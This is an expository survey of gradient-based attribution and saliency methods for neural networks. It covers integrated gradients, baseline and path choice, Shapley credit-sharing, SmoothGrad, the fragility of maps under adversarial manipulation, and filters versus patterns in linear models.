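The proof needs two conditions that the original paper didn't state. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that $F$ be continuous and have derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that Cantor's staircase meets this requirement and rises from 0 to 1, although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. They proved completeness for functions of limited steepness whose derivatives exist at almost every point of the path. The second condition can fail even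 in a simple network. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has a crease along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and no partial derivatives there, though few real inputs will lie exactly on such a line.

In practice, software adds up the gradients at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to get within 5% of the correct total, and up to 1,000 for a translation system. Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a single-step approximation of this calculation, and found it close in most of their experiments.

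One of the 2017 case studies is good evidence that the method can reveal something true about a network. In a model that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds, so the model did treat these atoms alike.

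Correcting for saturation helps more in some networks than in others. In the 2016 paper's test on 150 photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered GoogLeNet's score more than removing those ranked highest by the plain gradient. But Shrikumar and colleagues compared integrated gradients with gradient times input, which is a fairer test because both methods multiply by the input value. They erased up to 20% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits to turn one digit into another, and the two methods did about equally well. They concluded that saturation was probably uncommon in that task.

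### The baseline decides the answer

Both replies solve the zero-derivative problem by introducing a baseline, and the result depends on which baseline the user picks. If the baseline in the one-variable example is 1 instead of 0, the output is already 1 at the start of the path, so the attribution of $x$ is zero again.

Something similar happens with images when the baseline is black. The formula multiplies by $x_i-x_i'$, so every black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero, like the black tyre under gradient times input. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the example of a blackbird, whose dark feathers receive no attribution even if they decide the label. This doesn't violate Sensitivity(a), which applies only to features that differ from the baseline.

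Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero that also conveys "a complete absence of signal". A low score isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope to make its elephant score zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions for an elephant would partly reflect the alteration. The researchers considered a black image suitable for photographs, but noted that random noise also contains no object.

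For many kinds of data, it isn't clear what absence would look like. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes the baseline as the absence of signal, but in an electrocardiogram a flat trace could mean that the heart has stopped. Using the average input as the baseline also causes problems. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tested attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion around two lobes. With the average state as the baseline, integrated gradients gave all the variables little importance near the centre. This is the blackbird problem again, because states near the centre are close to the baseline. The paper also warns that the system may never reach its average state.

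A common remedy is to average over several baselines. One tutorial combines a black baseline with a white one, while expected gradients and GradientSHAP draw baselines from the training data. According to *FRInGe* (2026), averaging makes the attributions more stable and less dependent on any single baseline, but the user still has to choose which collection of inputs to draw from.

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) instead picks the baseline to fit the question. To explain why a network classifies a microscope slide as containing a tumour, it takes baselines from slides without one. The paper rejects a zero vector because it may have an unintended meaning for the network, and the average because it tends to favour the most common class. It reports clearer and more interpretable maps, but this is mainly evidence that the maps are plausible. A more convincing advantage is that the comparison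 is explicit, since the map shows what distinguishes this slide from healthy tissue.

### The input-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether a map changes when nothing about the model's behaviour does. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. To compensate, they corrected the biases of the first layer:

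$$b_2=b_1-w^{T}m$$

$m$ is the shift and $w$ is a unit's weight vector. After this correction, every unit in the second network has the same activation as the matching unit in the first. The two networks give the same output for every digit and have the same input gradients, so Kindermans and colleagues argue that the networks' saliency maps should be the same.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test, but gradient times input, LRP's basic rule and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero failed. A network with a single weight of 2 shows why. For a pixel value of 0.5, the attribution is $2\times0.5=1$. After the shift, the pixel value is −0.5 and the attribution is −1, although the bias keeps the output at 1.

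Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, because this value changes with the shift. Kindermans and colleagues then used a shift that varied from pixel to pixel. When they added a checkerboard pattern, the checkerboard appeared in the maps for both baselines. When they added a pattern computed from a drawing of a cat, the maps for a digit showed a cat. Only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from correlations in the data, was unaffected.

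The failure in these pictures comes more from the choice of baseline than from the formula. If we also add the shift $m$ to the baseline, the difference $x-x'$ and the gradients along the path stay the same, so the map does too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, state a similar requirement for changes of unit, which integrated gradients meets. Converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius must not change the attributions, provided that the baseline is converted too.

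The cat experiment used a uniform image as the baseline, but the second network corrects for the cat pattern in every input. For this network, a uniform image is therefore equivalent to a rough negative of the cat. The map correctly compared the digit with that negative, but treating the uniform image as neutral was a mistake.

This mistake is easy to make without noticing. A baseline of zero was a black image in the experiments of Sundararajan and colleagues, but a grey one in a later study of the same method. Kindermans and colleagues say that normalising the data would have prevented the failures in their examples, but not every possible failure. Passing the test isn't evidence that a method is faithful, because the plain gradient passes by ignoring the input values.

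### The path between baseline and input

The straight path from a black baseline to a photograph consists of dimmed copies of the photograph. If the baseline is another photograph, the path consists of blends of the two. Training data rarely includes such images, so a network's gradients on them may have little to do with how it classifies ordinary photographs.

Saturation also affects integrated gradients, but in a different way. Sundararajan and colleagues expected most of the attribution to come from the part of the path where the class score rises steeply. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). For 2,500 ImageNet photographs, they cut the path where the class score had completed 90% of its rise and computed attributions for each part separately. The table gives the average position of the cut (0 is the baseline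 and 1 the photograph), the overall size of the attributions after the cut relative to those before it, and the similarity of each part's attributions to the complete map (1 means the same pattern).

| Network | Position of the cut | Relative size, after to before | Similarity of full map to part before | Similarity of full map to part after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
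| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The part after the cut accounts for only 10% of the rise in the score, yet it dominates the map. This is compatible with completeness, which fixes only the total of the attributions, because large positive and negative attributions can cancel out. Keeping only the part before the cut gave less noisy maps and better removal scores in all three networks. For Inception-v3, the removal score was 0.284 for the first part, 0.249 for the complete map and 0.157 for the second part. Miglani and colleagues therefore advise users to plot the output along the path before trusting the map.

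Other researchers changed the path or the weight given to each part of it. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) focuses on the part of the path where the score rises. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the network's gradients to choose the path. *IG2* (2024) uses gradients to construct both the path and the baseline, and reports that its path leaves the saturated region faster. But an adaptive path makes it harder to state what a map means, because the comparison depends on the network and the input. Completeness doesn't determine which path is best, since it holds for any path along which the derivatives are well-behaved.

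*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) shows how path and baseline interact. It compares its own path with the straight and guided paths on 500 ImageNet photographs, using three baselines. The scores come from DiffID, a removal-based metric where higher is better.

| Path | Zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (integrated gradients) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
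| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Ordinary integrated gradients, which follows a straight path, scores nearly twice as high when the baseline is a blurred copy of the image instead of a zero image. The spectral path depends least on the baseline and has the highest average score, but the guided path scores slightly higher when the baseline is the average colour. The straight path beats the guided one only with the blurred baseline. These scores can't establish which baseline is right, because such metrics depend so much on what fills the removed pixels.

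### Sharing credit between features

Even with a fixed baseline and a straight path, integrated gradients can give no credit to a feature that was necessary for the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Along the path between them, $x_1$ is smaller, so the derivative is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. $x_1$ therefore gets all the credit, even though the output would have been 0 if $x_2$ had stayed at 0.

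The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the credit equally. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is switched from its baseline value to its actual value, averaged over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time. If $x_1$ is switched first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ is switched, so $x_2$ gets credit for the whole change of 1. In the other order, $x_1$ gets the credit, so each feature's Shapley value is ½.

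Sensitivity(a) doesn't help choose between these answers, because both features differ from the baseline. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, only $x_2$ would differ, and integrated gradients would give it all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues called preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective". Their main objection to Shapley values was practical, since a 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features and $10{,}000!$ possible orders. They also worried that mixtures of input and baseline could be very different from anything in the training data, although their own path has a milder version of this problem.

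DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives everything to $x_1$. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives each feature ½. They tested it on simulated DNA, with a network that had to detect whether a sequence contained two particular patterns. This task resembles the minimum, since both patterns must be present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally missed one pattern in sequences that contained both, and applying RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

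An equal split can look wrong in other cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the function $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2,2)$ with a baseline of zero. Shapley values give each input half of the result, although $x_1$ enters the product a hundred times and $x_2$ once. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, which seems fairer.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, argued for the method with two claims, neither of which was correct as stated. The first, based on a theorem about cost sharing, was that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path, satisfy a short list of axioms including completeness. The second was that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats symmetric features alike.

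Lundstrom and colleagues showed in 2022 that the borrowed theorem assumes costs never fall when demand rises, but a class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter. Without this assumption, methods that use paths that double back also satisfy the axioms, although the theorem was supposed to rule them out. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no feature may get a negative attribution if the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input. The methods that satisfy all the axioms, including Shapley values, are averages over paths that never double back.

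Lerma and Lucas found a counterexample to the claim that only a straight path satisfies the symmetry axiom. Their path is straight whenever two features have equal values at both ends, and curved otherwise. The axiom covers only the first case, so their path also satisfies it. They called the counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines.

In 2023, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved four corrected versions of the uniqueness claim. One shows that symmetry and the requirement about units of measurement together single out integrated gradients among methods whose paths never double back. Another uses a rule for dividing credit between the variables in products such as $x_1^{100}x_2$. The proofs justify the method only for people who accept the extra axioms, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

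In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, and they want studies to report the assumptions behind every map. This is reasonable for $\min(x_1,x_2)$, where both answers are defensible. It is less convincing for the blackbird, because whether the network relied on the dark feathers is a clear question, and one can't answer it with a black baseline.

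## Why are gradient maps noisy and easy to change?

Gradient maps tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas that mean nothing to a person. An imperceptible change to the image can also produce a very different map. Much of this happens because a ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space. The class score changes continuously from one region to the next, but its gradient can jump at the border.

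The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$, which Montavon and colleagues used to argue for LRP's continuity, has such a border along the line $x_1=x_2$. Its gradient is $(1,0)$ on one side and $(0,1)$ on the other. To measure continuity, they look for the largest change in the explanation relative to the distance between two inputs:

$$\max_{x\neq x'}\frac{\|R(x)-R(x')\|_1}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

The ratio is about 14 for the gradients at $(3,2.9)$ and $(2.9,3)$. It grows without limit as the two points approach each other from opposite sides of the line $x_1=x_2$, because the distance between them shrinks while the explanation still changes by 2.

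In their experiment with the moving handwritten 2, the network's score for "2" varied relatively little, while the sensitivity in each quadrant of the image swung up and down.

Large image classifiers behave similarly. *SmoothGrad* added a faint noise pattern to a photograph in tiny steps and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The first and last images looked identical, and the network labelled the image correctly at every step, but the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated sharply.

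### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how similar a network's gradients are at different inputs. They began with networks that had one input, 200 ReLUs per hidden layer and random weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring points had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

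They explained this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network whose units are active, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Two inputs have similar gradients if they activate many of the same paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in every layer, and that two inputs have a quarter of the units in common, as if each unit tossed a coin. Across $L$ layers, one input then activates a fraction $(1/2)^L$ of the paths, and two inputs share $(1/4)^L$. The correlation between their gradients is the ratio of the two:

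$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L}=\frac{1}{2^L}$$

For $L=24$ this is 1 in 16,777,216, or about 0.00000006.

Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Skip connections alone slow the correlation's decline to $(3/4)^L$, which is still only 0.001 for 24 layers. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer to a standard average and spread, slows the decline much more. The correlation then falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales each layer's contribution. For $\beta=1$ and $L=24$, it is about 0.2.

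The theorem covers only untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering, so the formula doesn't show that a trained classifier's map is mostly noise. The assumption about shared units also fails for two nearly identical photographs, which would normally both activate far more than a quarter of the units. Shattering at the start of training can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 has skip connections and batch normalisation and still gives noisy maps after training.

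### Smoothing the gradient

If the gradient at one point is unrepresentative, an obvious remedy is to average the gradients around it. In an appendix to their 2009 paper, Baehrens and colleagues suggested using the mean of all the gradients in a box around the point. They had noticed that an outlier in the training data distorts a classifier's probabilities nearby, and distorts the gradients even more. But they also remarked that the model itself is wrong near an outlier. In that case, averaging hides a fault in the model that the plain gradient correctly shows.

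SmoothGrad is the best-known version of this idea. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes a gradient map $M_c$ for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_c(x+\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

As $n$ grows, the average approaches the gradient of a blurred class score, which is the score averaged over all noisy versions of the image. Take $\max(x_1,x_2)$ again, with $\sigma=0.5$. At $(3,2.9)$, the noise makes $x_2$ the larger input about 44% of the time, so the smoothed gradient is about $(0.56,0.44)$. At $(2.9,3)$ it is about $(0.44,0.56)$, so it no longer jumps between the two points. The smoothed gradient describes the function around a point better than the plain gradient does, but it is less accurate at the point itself. At $(3,2.9)$, a tiny change to $x_2$ has no effect on the output, yet the smoothed gradient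 gives $x_2$ almost half of the sensitivity.

The evidence that SmoothGrad improves maps was visual. Its developers looked at 200 random images and found its maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range looked best, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. This shows that the maps are more plausible. The paper doesn't rule out that the scattered pixels in a raw map are central to the network's decision, and if they are, smoothing removes evidence. Ordinary SmoothGrad did badly in the retraining tests of Hooker and colleagues, so those tests don't support the claim that it makes maps more faithful.

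Smoothing can also add errors. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that SmoothGrad's noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, so the average includes gradients computed on invalid images. It estimates the resulting noise at up to 12.6% in almost every map.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) describe smoothing as explaining a simpler surrogate instead of the network itself. They call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap" and measure it for several methods. They also say that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and a faithful map of such a network would have to look speckled.

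Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that smoothing might lead someone comparing two models to overestimate how much they have in common. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version, which had been taught to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. The second network's plain gradients are already fairly smooth. As they raised the number of SmoothGrad samples, without changing either network, the ordinary network's maps became up to 1.4 times as similar to the other network's plain gradient maps. In one example, the similarity rose from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 means identical.

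### Changing the map but not the label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small changes to an image that alter its saliency map but not its predicted label. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, labelled correctly.

As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by a fixed amount. With a change of 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. So a map's details can change a lot without any attacker. This measure is strict, though, because it counts a bright spot that moves by one pixel as a miss. They also found that random noise didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

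Their deliberate attacks were much more effective. In up to 300 small steps, one attack adjusted the pixels to lower the importance of the top-ranked ones, and another to move the map's centre of mass as far as possible. The network's labels didn't change, and its confidence hardly did. A third attack moved importance to a region they chose, such as from a trailer truck in a photograph to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, but still vulnerable.

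For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the change in the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

where $S$ is the class score and $H$ is the Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the map never changes. In a non-linear one, every entry of $H\delta$ is a sum over all the pixels, and thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one. The formula needs a smooth function, so to find the perturbations Ghorbani and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation, then tested the results on the original network.

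Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. They started from an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$, usually the map of some other image, and searched for an altered image $x_{adv}$ that minimised

$$\|h(x_{adv})-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x_{adv})-g(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the explanation method and $g$ is the network's full list of outputs. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the outputs close to their original values, and $\gamma$ sets their relative weight.

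They attacked 100 ImageNet images on VGG-16 for each of six explanation methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. All six produced maps that closely resembled the target maps. Every label stayed the same, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001. One photograph of a dog produced the map of a cat, and another manipulated map contained the text "this explanation was manipulated". Results were comparable on three other networks.

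The attack worked on LRP even with the deep Taylor rules, which Montavon and colleagues had recommended partly for their continuity. This was possible because a continuous map can still change a lot when the input changes slightly.

### Curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues used geometry to explain the attack on the plain gradient. All the images with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient at any image is perpendicular to it. To change the gradient's direction but not the score, an attacker has to move along the surface to a place where the surface tilts differently. If a tiny step is enough, the surface must be strongly curved.

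A ReLU network's surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp creases. Replacing each ReLU with the softplus function rounds off the creases:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$$

This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in residual networks. A large $\beta$ gives a close copy of the ReLU, and a small one gives a gentle bend. For softplus networks, they proved that the change in the gradient's direction between two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface is at most

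$$\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0)$$

where $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the network's weights. Lowering $\beta$ therefore lowers the limit on what an attacker can achieve. The theorem doesn't show that a network with a large $\beta$ must be vulnerable, because it gives only an upper limit.

Their defence leaves the classifier unchanged and computes the map from a copy with softplus activations, with $\beta$ around 1. On manipulated images, this approximately recovered the original map for all six methods. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also less successful than attacks on the ordinary ones. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. For a network with a single layer, they proved that softplus smoothing and SmoothGrad are closely related. The drawback, which Mehrpanah and colleagues also describe, is that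 the map explains a different function from the one that made the prediction.

### Changing the model but not its accuracy

Someone who controls the model can change its saliency maps without altering the images. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) continued training three standard image classifiers with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded misleading maps. One version made the maps highlight the frame of the picture, wherever the object was. Another tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in images that contained both.

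The altered maps appeared across the whole ImageNet validation set. Top-1 accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by about 1. Heo and colleagues trained networks to fool LRP and Grad-CAM, and found that fooling one method often fooled others, including a gradient map computed at a late layer.

They were worried that developers could mislead regulators. In their example, a network predicts people's income, and its LRP scores show that it relies heavily on race and sex. A developer who doesn't want to fix the problem retrains the network so that the scores no longer show this, while its accuracy stays the same. This is a realistic danger, but equal accuracy doesn't prove that the retrained network still uses race and sex. It might have learned to use other features instead, which could be tested by changing the race and sex inputs and observing the output.

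*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why such manipulation is possible. Real data fill only a thin surface in the space of possible inputs. The model's outputs on that surface determine its derivatives along the surface, but a manipulator can freely choose the derivatives in directions that leave it. Suppose two features are always equal in the data. The models $x_1$ and $101x_1-100x_2$ give the same output on all real data, so no accuracy test on that data can distinguish them, but their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(101,-100)$.

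### Seeds and settings

Many methods also give different maps for the same image and model if the user changes a setting. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 1,735 ImageNet images, using GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of each. The problem affects SmoothGrad and several alternatives to gradients, but not the plain gradient, which has no settings to change.

LIME, for example, hides random groups of pixels and estimates how much each group matters to the prediction. Running it again with a different random seed often gives a different map. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest blur that removes the evidence for a class, and its maps vary with the seed, the strength of the blur and the number of search steps. Occlusion maps depend on the size of the patch used to cover part of the image. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide in the image, patches of up to 29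 pixels gave a blank map because they hid too little of the ball to affect the score. For a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball.

Averaging can hide these differences. Changing LIME's random seed altered individual maps but barely changed its average insertion score over the data set. Changing the number of pixel groups changed that average 130 times as much. A method can therefore have a stable benchmark score even though its explanation of any one image depends partly on chance.

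Methods that avoid gradients, such as LIME and occlusion, aren't necessarily more stable when the input changes. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), adding a little noise to handwritten digits hardly affected the predicted probability but changed the explanations considerably. Those from LIME and occlusion changed the most.

### An accurate report of an unstable network?

Ghorbani and colleagues defended the gradient when discussing their own attack. A saliency map measures the network's sensitivity at one image, and after the attack it correctly measures the sensitivity at a slightly different image. They attribute the difference between the two maps to the network's fragility rather than to a flaw in the method.

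Adversarially trained networks provide good evidence for this. Bansal and colleagues added noise to images and compared the plain gradient maps before and after. The rank correlation between the maps was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained networks as for ordinary ones, which suggests that the ordinary networks' correlations were close to zero. The contrast was smaller by a different measure, which gave a similarity of 0.81 for the adversarially trained ResNet and 0.47 for the ordinary one on a picture of a goblet. The method was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the networks. However, the adversarially trained ResNet was less accurate, scoring 56% on ImageNet compared with 76% for the ordinary one.

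This supports the gradient as a measure of sensitivity but not as an explanation of the prediction. In the example of the two equal features, the gradient $(101,-100)$ correctly describes what would happen if the features had different values, which they never do in the data. Similarly, the cat-shaped map of the dog photograph may accurately show the network's gradient at that image. But all the network's outputs stayed within about 0.001 of their old values, so it would be surprising if it had begun to recognise the dog from pixels arranged like a cat.

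*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that adversarial training makes gradient maps sharper, but finds that it can make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output. The paper proposes smoothing the network's feature maps as well.

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared maps of chest X-rays from an early and a late stage of training. They made the maps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM, rather than with plain input gradients. They kept only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table shows how much the highlighted regions overlapped between the two stages, where 1 is a perfect match.

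| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps under one method, and DenseNet201 under the other. Elangovan and Ting exaggerate in calling this a complete reversal, because ResNet50V2 ranks last under both. But the table still shows that a map's stability doesn't depend on the network alone. The networks also changed between the two stages, so some of the changes in the maps may correctly reflect that.

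A stable map isn't necessarily a good one. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measured how much maps change when the input changes slightly, so higher scores mean less stability. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on a convolutional network but 17.18 on a vision transformer. Attention rollout scored 0.09 on the same transformer, but its maps were nearly flat and didn't highlight any particular part of the image.

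## Do gradients show the signal even in a linear model?

Linear models don't suffer from saturation or unstable gradients, because their gradient is the same at every input. Simonyan and colleagues based their argument for saliency maps on such a model, writing that the size of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. Brain researchers commonly read linear classifiers the same way, taking large weights to mark the brain regions involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) that this can be badly wrong. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

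### A weight that only cancels noise

In their simplest example, channel $x_1$ picks up the brain signal of interest plus the patient's heartbeat, and channel $x_2$ picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best linear classifier has weights $(1,-1)$. The two weights are equal in magnitude, although $x_2$ contains none of the signal.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, turned this example against gradient-based explanations. They divided the data into a signal, which contains information about the target $y$, and a distractor, which doesn't:

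$$x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}y+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\epsilon,\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w^{T}x=y$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the strength of the distractor and is unrelated to $y$. If $y=0.5$ and $\epsilon=2$, the input is $(2.5,2)$ and the model correctly outputs 0.5. The gradient is $(1,-1)$, so a sensitivity map colours both channels equally. Gradient times input gives $(2.5,-2)$, as do LRP's basic rule and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. These attributions add up to 0.5, so they satisfy completeness, but the signal contributes only $(0.5,0)$ to them and the rest comes from the distractor. With a distractor ten times as strong, they would be $(20.5,-20)$ for the same output.

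In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. The two classes differ on average in $x_1$ but not in $x_2$, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Alone, $x_1$ correlates with the class label at 0.83 and $x_2$ at 0.04. The best combination, $x_1+2x_2$, reaches 0.92. Squaring these weights would assign 80% of the sensitivity to $x_2$.

### Filters and patterns

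The weights form a filter that extracts $y$ from the data. The pattern is the direction in which the data move when $y$ changes. In the heartbeat example, the filter is $(1,-1)$ and the pattern is $(1,0)$.

The filter's dot product with the signal direction must be 1, so that the output equals $y$, and its dot product with the distractor direction must be 0, so that the distractor cancels out. With two channels, these conditions fully determine the weights.

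| Signal direction | Distractor direction | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, −0.5) |
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

When the distractor changes direction, the weights must change direction too to keep cancelling it, even though the signal hasn't moved. But when the signal direction changes from $(1,0)$ to $(3,1)$, the weights shrink and keep the same ratio, even though $x_2$ now carries information about $y$. So nobody could tell from the weights alone whether $x_2$ is informative.

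The effect depends on noise that several inputs share. If each input has its own independent noise, subtraction can't cancel it, and the best weights follow the signal direction. Kindermans and colleagues expect both kinds of noise to influence the weights in practice.

Recovering the pattern requires data as well as the model. Haufe and colleagues compute it from the covariance between each input and the model's output $\hat y$:

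$$a=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,\hat y]}{\mathrm{var}[\hat y]}$$

In the heartbeat example, $x_1$ rises by one on average when the output rises by one, so $a_1=1$. The heartbeat is unrelated to the output, so $a_2=0$.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues extended this calculation to deep networks by estimating a pattern for every neuron from its inputs and outputs on training images. A ReLU blocks negative values, so a neuron's weights need to cancel the distractor only when the neuron is active. They therefore estimated separate patterns for positive and negative weighted sums. Estimating the patterns took three to four hours on four GPUs, but afterwards each map needs only one backward pass.

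PatternNet backpropagates with the patterns in place of the weights to show the signal that the network detected. PatternAttribution uses the product of weight and pattern to show how much each part of the signal contributed. For the input $(2.5,2)$, both give $(0.5,0)$.

PatternAttribution in effect chooses a reference input for deep Taylor decomposition. In the example, the right reference is the distractor, $(2,2)$, because subtracting it from the input leaves only the signal. No fixed baseline could do this for every input, because the distractor's strength varies.

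Kindermans and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like the example, using VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs. They subtracted the estimated signal from each neuron's input and measured how well the remainder predicted the neuron's output, which it should do poorly if the estimate is good. Using the weights as the signal direction removed some of the information in the first layer, but in higher layers it did little better than a random direction. The learned patterns removed much more. This suggests that the weights in a trained network largely serve to cancel distractors. However, the test favours the learned patterns, because the researchers had fitted them to remove exactly this kind of correlation.

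They also removed image patches in order of ranked importance, and the network's confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, when PatternAttribution did the ranking. But a simpler version with one pattern per neuron did worse than gradient times input, even though its signal estimates in the convolutional layers were nearly as good as the full version's. Good estimates for single neurons therefore don't guarantee a good map for the whole network.

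### Tests with suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because it improves a prediction without being related to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker differs between them. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by adjusting the marker for sex. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease.

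One study tested explanation methods on linear classifiers and 100 artificial data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal was in the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor was in the upper left and upper right, so any importance assigned to the right half was a false positive. The main score was the chance that a signal pixel ranks above a pixel without signal, where 0.5 is guessing. Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values scored only about 0.6. LRP and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did moderately well. The linear pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to a perfect score.

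However, the PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for a single image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image itself. They may therefore have described the data set more than the individual prediction.

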